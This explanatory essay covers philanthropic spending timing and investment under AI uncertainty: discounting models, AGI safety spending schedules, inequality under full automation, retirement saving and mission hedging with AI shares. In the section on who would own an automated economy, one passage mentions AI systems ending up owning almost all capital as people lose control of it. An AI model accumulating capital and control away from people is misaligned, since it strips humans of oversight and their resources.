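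Waiting also lets donors learn. Someone giving money away two hundred years ago couldn't have known that bed nets prevent malaria. Unless today is an unusually important moment, a better opportunity will probably arise later.

In Trammell's most extreme example, a fund earns 4.4% a year for 279 years and grows 165,000-fold, while investors in rich countries become 250 times richer. He calculated that giving the money to those future investors would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. This result depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, the fund would do 660 times as much good as giving the original sum to investors in rich countries today. But with γ = 2, it would do only 2.6 times as much, far too little to outweigh the gap between today's rich and poor.

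Trammell set out the theory in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). His research motivated the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, according to Forethought's profile page *Philip Trammell*. For ordinary times and γ = 1, he advises spending at rate ρ. In the 2020 interview, he guessed that effective altruism funders were spending about 5% a year, which he thought was a little high.

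How fast a fund should spend also depends on other donors' plans. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones do all the later spending. A patient foundation can therefore leave today's problems to governments and other donors, unless a minimum payout rule requires it to spend now.

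### The case for spending now

Some problems become more expensive to solve. Mintz and Hagle give climate change and medical research as examples of problems where spending early might do more good, and note that future generations will have their own, perhaps richer, philanthropists. Poor people's incomes may also grow. If they grow by 7% a year and a fund earns 5%, then with γ = 1 the fund's money does about 2% less good for them with each year of delay.

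AI's effect on that last argument depends on who shares in the growth. If the poorest people's incomes grew by 20% a year in a boom, a fund earning 22% would gain slightly by waiting at γ = 1 but lose badly at γ = 2. If their incomes didn't grow, the same fund would have nine times as much to give them after waiting ten years.

Trammell's rule also applies only to ordinary times, and even in 2020 he accepted that the arguments for the present being unusually important had some merit. Those arguments are stronger if one accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. A fund that waits can also miss opportunities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work, such as developing a strong AI safety community in China, takes many years, so it is often worth starting now even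 if AI arrives late.

### When to spend on AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder whose only goal is for AGI to go well. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. Each year the funder can save money, pay for safety research or buy influence over AI developers. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the range. A 2% discount rate accounts for the risk of other catastrophes.

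Starting early works better in the model because a late rush is inefficient. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more progress, so spending $100 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much progress as spending $1 billion in one year. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it.

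The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030. It gives ranges for the hard cases with later arrival because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
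| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Actual spending at the time was at most 3%, by their estimate. The best plan usually raised the chance of success by 5–15%, in relative terms, compared with spending only the investment returns. Compared with spending 4% a year, the gain ranged from 2% if safety was hard and AGI was due around 2050 to 39% if safety was of medium difficulty and the median date for AGI was 2030.

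If AGI is close and safety is hard, the funder should spend fastest, because it has little time to get off the flat bottom of the S-curve. If safety is hard but AGI is decades away, slower spending lets the fund grow until it can afford a serious attempt. Funders also do better with a warning. In the model, being able to spend 10% of their money in the last six months before AGI raised the measure of success by 36%.

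The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". More than half of the $32 billion he counted as the movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for and gives no value to money left over after AGI arrives. Both omissions probably make spending look more urgent.

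One reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was much too high for risks other than AI. Another found it strange that spending peaked after the single most likely year for AGI. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is probably close. Both models favor faster spending when AGI is nearer, but their rates differ by a factor of up to seven.

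### Who would own an automated economy?

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if AI replaced all labour, small differences in spending could decide who owns most of the world. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as long as machines need workers, adding machines lowers returns and raises wages. Full automation would remove this check on inequality.

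They illustrate the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 in the United States today, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63. Under full automation, they think it might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return. If some people kept saving a larger share or earning a higher return, inequality would keep rising. The eventual owners would be those who started out richest, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and bound their heirs to do the same.

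Trammell and Patel also expect a growing share of income to go to foundations that spend slowly. They write that the 5% minimum payout would be "close to meaningless" because returns would be many times higher. The payout would indeed barely slow the growth of a foundation's wealth, but the foundation's share of income also depends on what other owners spend. If all income comes from capital, the economy grows at the return on capital minus the average spending rate of its owners. A foundation that earns the same return as other owners therefore gains share only if it spends a smaller fraction of its wealth than they do on average.

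| Owners' γ (with ρ = 1%) | Average spending rate at a 22% return | Economic growth | Yearly growth in the share of a foundation spending 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21% | –4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |

With γ = 2, the foundation's share would almost quadruple in twenty years. With γ = 1, it would fall by more than half, so the 5% minimum would matter a great deal.

To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital. They also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations already must. They admit that a capital tax would slow growth and that owners could quickly move their capital abroad. At a return of 100%, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country could, within a year, have twice as much there as in the high-tax country.

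Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a capital tax is essentially the only remedy. They have since clarified that taxing consumption could also make after-tax incomes more equal, though it would leave wealth concentrated.

*Dos Capital* disputes the argument's assumptions, including that property will pass safely to people's descendants and that the world will keep supporting humans. A commenter on the original essay similarly expects AI systems to end up owning almost all capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than people could. This is the most serious objection for anyone planning to save for centuries. If people lose control of 5% of their remaining capital each year, a fund that spends nothing and earns the same return as the AI owners still loses 92%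 of its share of total capital in fifty years.

### Saving for retirement

One rule of thumb for people who expect transformative AI soon is to multiply their normal retirement saving by the chance that AI won't have transformed the economy by the time they retire. This cuts saving too much. Ignoring interest and impatience, someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 should save a third of their income if they are sure to need the savings. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make the savings irrelevant, through extinction or abundance, the rule of thumb gives 17%. The best rate is 20% with γ = 1 and 26% with γ = 2, because having too little in an ordinary retirement is much worse than having too much in a rich one.

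AI could also make savings more important by ending a worker's career early. The amount the worker would need depends on the return on their savings. An income of $30,000 a year requires $600,000 of capital at a 5% return, but only $136,000 at 22%. If the worker held only safe bonds and the bonds' return fell to zero, as it nearly does in Maresca's 2026 model, thirty years of that income would require $900,000.

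Young savers can make up for saving too little more easily than older ones. Someone who saves 20% instead of 33% for the first five years of a 40-year career, and then decides that AI won't arrive in time, can catch up by saving about 35% for the remaining 35 years. Someone who undersaves in the last five years before retirement has no time left to catch up.

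## Should donors concerned about AI hold more AI shares?

Donors who want to make AI safer may have a reason to hold AI shares that doesn't apply to ordinary investors. If AI shares rise when AI advances quickly, and money also does more good then, the shares provide the most money when it is most useful. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this strategy mission hedging.

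### From tobacco to AI

Roth Tran, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, considers a foundation that fights a harmful activity such as smoking. Most foundations either refuse to own tobacco shares or ignore their mission when they invest. She suggests that some foundations should instead buy more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight it. If smokers quit and tobacco companies fail, the foundation loses money, but it no longer needs that money to fight smoking.

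This works only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Suppose a $1 million advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit. It helps 100,000 people if there are 10 million smokers and 200,000 if there are 20 million. A clinic that can treat 5,000 people for $1 million helps the same number either way, so it has much less reason to hedge.

Investors usually diversify to avoid risks that affect only one company or industry. In Roth Tran's model, a foundation may want such a risk if the investment returns more when the problem the foundation works on is worse. The foundation must weigh this benefit against any difference in expected returns or market risk, donations it might lose, help the purchase might give the company, and its managers' distaste for owning the shares. AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) adds that the strategy suits foundations with a specific cause,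 not universities with broad aims.

Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, extended the idea to AI, factory farming and career choice. In his climate example, an ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 whatever happens, while fossil-fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fossil-fuel shares earn 30% less on average but buy 3,050 years of healthy life instead of 2,750. At these returns, hedging is better only if money is more than four times as useful under severe warming as under mild warming.

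### How much of the hedge to hold

Suppose fast AI progress has a 20% chance. An AI hedge triples in value if it happens and loses half otherwise, while cash keeps its value. The hedge is fairly priced, because 20% of 3 plus 80% of 0.5 is 1. A donor puts a share w of the fund into it. The good the fund does is proportional to the logarithm of its size, multiplied by k if progress is fast. The donor therefore maximises

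0.2k ln(1 + 2w) + 0.8 ln(1 – 0.5w)

and the best share is

w = (k – 1)/(2 + 0.5k)

If money is equally useful in both cases, k is 1 and the donor should hold none of the hedge. If it is twice as useful under fast progress, the best share is one third. A $100 million fund would then become $167 million under fast progress and $83 million otherwise. Holding that share is as good as adding 5% to the fund in both cases. If money is half as useful under fast progress, the best share is –22%, so the donor should short the hedge.

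The best allocation also depends on risk aversion (γ) and the hedge's price. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the best allocation at k = 2 from 33% to 15%. A hedge that rises only 2.5-fold under fast progress loses 10% on average, but a donor with γ = 1 and k = 2 should still put 22% in it. If it only doubles, they should hold none. AI shares may be this expensive if workers also want them as insurance, as they do in Chen's model.

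### Is money more useful when AI advances quickly?

If AI advances quickly, researchers have less time to find safety methods, so each idea a donor funds matters more. If progress is slow, someone else will probably find it in time. But fast progress might leave too little time to hire researchers and run experiments, in which case k could be below 1.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* points out that what matters is how a donor's wealth correlates with the good each dollar does, rather than with how bad the world is. Suppose AI safety is hopeless if progress is very fast but achievable if it is slow. Donors should then want more money in the slow case, even though the fast one is more dangerous. Holding assets that pay off in the slow case would also make the overall outcome less certain, so it would not be hedging.

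### Dickens's comparison with a leveraged portfolio

In 2022 the researcher Michael Dickens estimated whether AI safety donors should hedge in practice. He imagined a donor selling a little of a "legacy" asset, such as shares in the company that made them rich, and buying either the portfolio with the best return for its risk or a hedge such as a basket of AI shares.

| Asset | Expected return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
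|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Global portfolio of shares and bonds | 5% | 9% | 0 |
| "Factor" portfolio (mainly cheap and recently rising shares, plus trend-following) | 9% | 13% | –0.1 |
| AI hedge | 7% | 25% | Varied; 0.5 as a likely upper limit |

Dickens mainly assumed that the usefulness of money rises in proportion to AI progress, so the benefit of hedging depends on how unpredictable that progress is. He measured that unpredictability in three ways. The revenue of US industries had a typical yearly volatility of 17.6% from 1973 to 2013, and AI performance on standard tests had a volatility of 15.4% from 1985 to 2019. Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive implied a volatility of only 4–9%.

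The available hedges tracked progress poorly. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns averaged 0.21. An index of chipmakers had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test results, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. The chip index was somewhat more closely correlated with the computing power used to train AI models, at 0.33 compared with the S&P 500's 0.20. These comparisons cover at most 14 years.

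Dickens then assumed that donors could borrow at 2% to raise each investment's volatility to 30%. The global portfolio would return about 12% a year and the factor portfolio 19%. The same arithmetic gives the AI hedge only 8%. The hedge never beat the factor portfolio under his main assumptions, but it could beat the global portfolio:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs to beat the global portfolio |
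|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible value is enough |

He also tried a model in which wealth compounds until transformative AI arrives, and hedging came out worse under every reasonable set of inputs. Overall, he was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move additional money into a hedge.

This result depends largely on how little the usefulness of money changes in Dickens's main model, where a dollar does about 15% more good if AI progress is 15% ahead of expectations. In the one-period example, k = 1.15 justifies a holding of only 6%. Someone who thinks fast progress would double the value of safety funding should hedge far more, but Dickens admits he had no strong justification for any particular relationship.

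The result also depends on borrowing. Dickens thinks donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because the global portfolio's advantage comes from leverage. He estimated that almost no donors in the effective altruism movement were borrowing to invest. Borrowing enough to reach his target of 30% volatility is also dangerous. In his historical data, US shares leveraged to that level lost 81% between 2000 and 2009. For a foundation that won't borrow, his analysis is therefore weak evidence against hedging, although a world share index might earn as much as AI shares with less risk.

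His data end in 2021, when AI was a small part of most large technology companies. Investors can now buy shares in companies whose profits depend much more directly on AI, so a better hedge may exist. But a hedge should rise when advanced AI looks closer, and Nvidia's shares fell this autumn even as forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier.

### Hedging is not a bet that AI shares are cheap

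A donor may also want AI shares because they think the market underestimates AI. This is ordinary profit-seeking, and it applies equally to someone saving for retirement or funding malaria nets. Dickens found that this belief could easily change his answer. Even with a correlation of 0.2 and AI volatility of 10%, the hedge would beat the global portfolio if AI shares outperformed the stock market by one percentage point a year. AI shares would need to outperform by 10 points a year for the hedge to beat the factor portfolio under the same assumptions.

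In the one-period example, the market price implies a 20% chance of fast progress. A donor who puts the chance at 33% has odds twice the market's, which has the same effect on the best holding as doubling k.

| Donor's probability of fast progress | Money half as useful under fast progress | Equally useful | Twice as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the market) | –22% | 0% | 33% |
| 33% | 0% | 33% | 75% |

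A donor who is confident that AI shares are underpriced might still be right to hold none, if the profits would come when money does less good. If prices later rose to match the donor's view, the donor could no longer expect to profit from underpricing, but any reason to hedge would remain. Fees, volatility and the risk of choosing the wrong company would reduce how much the donor should hold, as they do in the two-state portfolio model.

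### Does buying AI shares speed up AI?

Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can still help the company by pushing up its share price, which makes raising money cheaper. Roth Tran finds little evidence that a typical foundation's purchases have a large effect of this kind. Joining the S&P 500, which brings in many new buyers at once, raises a share's price by at most about 3%. In one model she cites, investors who avoid polluters must make up at least 20% of the market before a polluting company cleans up.

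An investor who buys newly issued shares, by contrast, gives money directly to an AI developer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Even then, a $100 million purchase would have been about 0.1% of Anthropic's sale, and another buyer would probably have taken the shares. The objection is strongest for early investments in start-ups that might not otherwise find funding, and Hillebrandt warns against mission hedging in that situation.

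### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns AI shares can lose money when investors expect tighter rules on AI, as they did in early November. A hedge is meant to work this way, because the donor needs less money if regulation has reduced the danger. But owning the shares also gives the donor a reason not to fund campaigns for such rules.

Donors can avoid personal gain by moving their AI shares to a charity. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Donors who do this are no longer tempted by the chance to get richer, but they can still be tempted to protect a fund they hope to give away. A donor could reduce that temptation by letting someone without AI investments choose the grants.

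Recipients have a conflict of interest too, especially if they evaluate the companies whose shares fund them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs. It also reports a concern that safety groups funded by AI wealth could look like lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders. If those groups lost credibility this way, better returns on donors' shares would not restore it.

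### Money that arrives too late

A hedge is useful only if its owner can sell it and spend the money in time. Canelakes reports that most Anthropic shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the November listing, and that the company's seven co-founders may have to wait up to a year. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, some of the money from these shares could come after the period when safety research matters most.

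Even if the money arrives in time, donors may find it hard to use quickly. Under Cook and Corlouer's assumption about rushed research, a hedge that tripled the research budget for one year would produce only about 39% more progress. A donor who expects a short warning might do better to fund research now than to wait for a hedge to pay off.

### AI safety donors already depend on AI shares

Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". It gave more than $580 million to AI safety under its old name, Open Philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Anthropic's listing could make much larger sums available, but the value of those sums depends on that one company's share price.

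According to Canelakes, Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be more than twice the $580 million. A $10 fall in the share price would reduce the total by about $16 billion. The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can revoke those pledges. All of these donors may also prefer other causes.

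If Anthropic succeeds, the charitable fund's value should rise faster than the share price. The fund owns 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as reported, the first addition would come at $124.50, which is 42% above the 23 November price. With the added shares, the fund would then be worth roughly twice as much as on 23 November.

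This matters for new donors because an extra dollar does less good when other donors have plenty. Suppose money is twice as useful under fast AI progress, at the same level of funding, but a field with $100 million has 60% of it in the AI hedge from the one-period example. The field will have $220 million if progress is fast and $70 million if it is slow, so an extra dollar would do only 64% as much good under fast progress as under slow progress. The field as a whole should have a third of its money in the hedge, so a new donor with $80 million should hold none. A new donor with less should short it, if they could do so cheaply and safely.

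According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that his own donations are worth more now if Anthropic employees are about to give large sums to the same charities.

Anthropic shares are also an imperfect hedge against AI progress. If a less careful rival took the lead, AI might become more dangerous while Anthropic's shares fell, leaving safety groups short of money when they needed it most. Donors who hold Anthropic shares could reduce this risk by selling some when allowed and buying a broad index fund. Other donors have a reason to hold fewer AI shares than they otherwise would, because AI-linked donors already hold many. This reason doesn't apply if they fund work that AI-linked donors are unlikely to support, such as campaigns for a pause.
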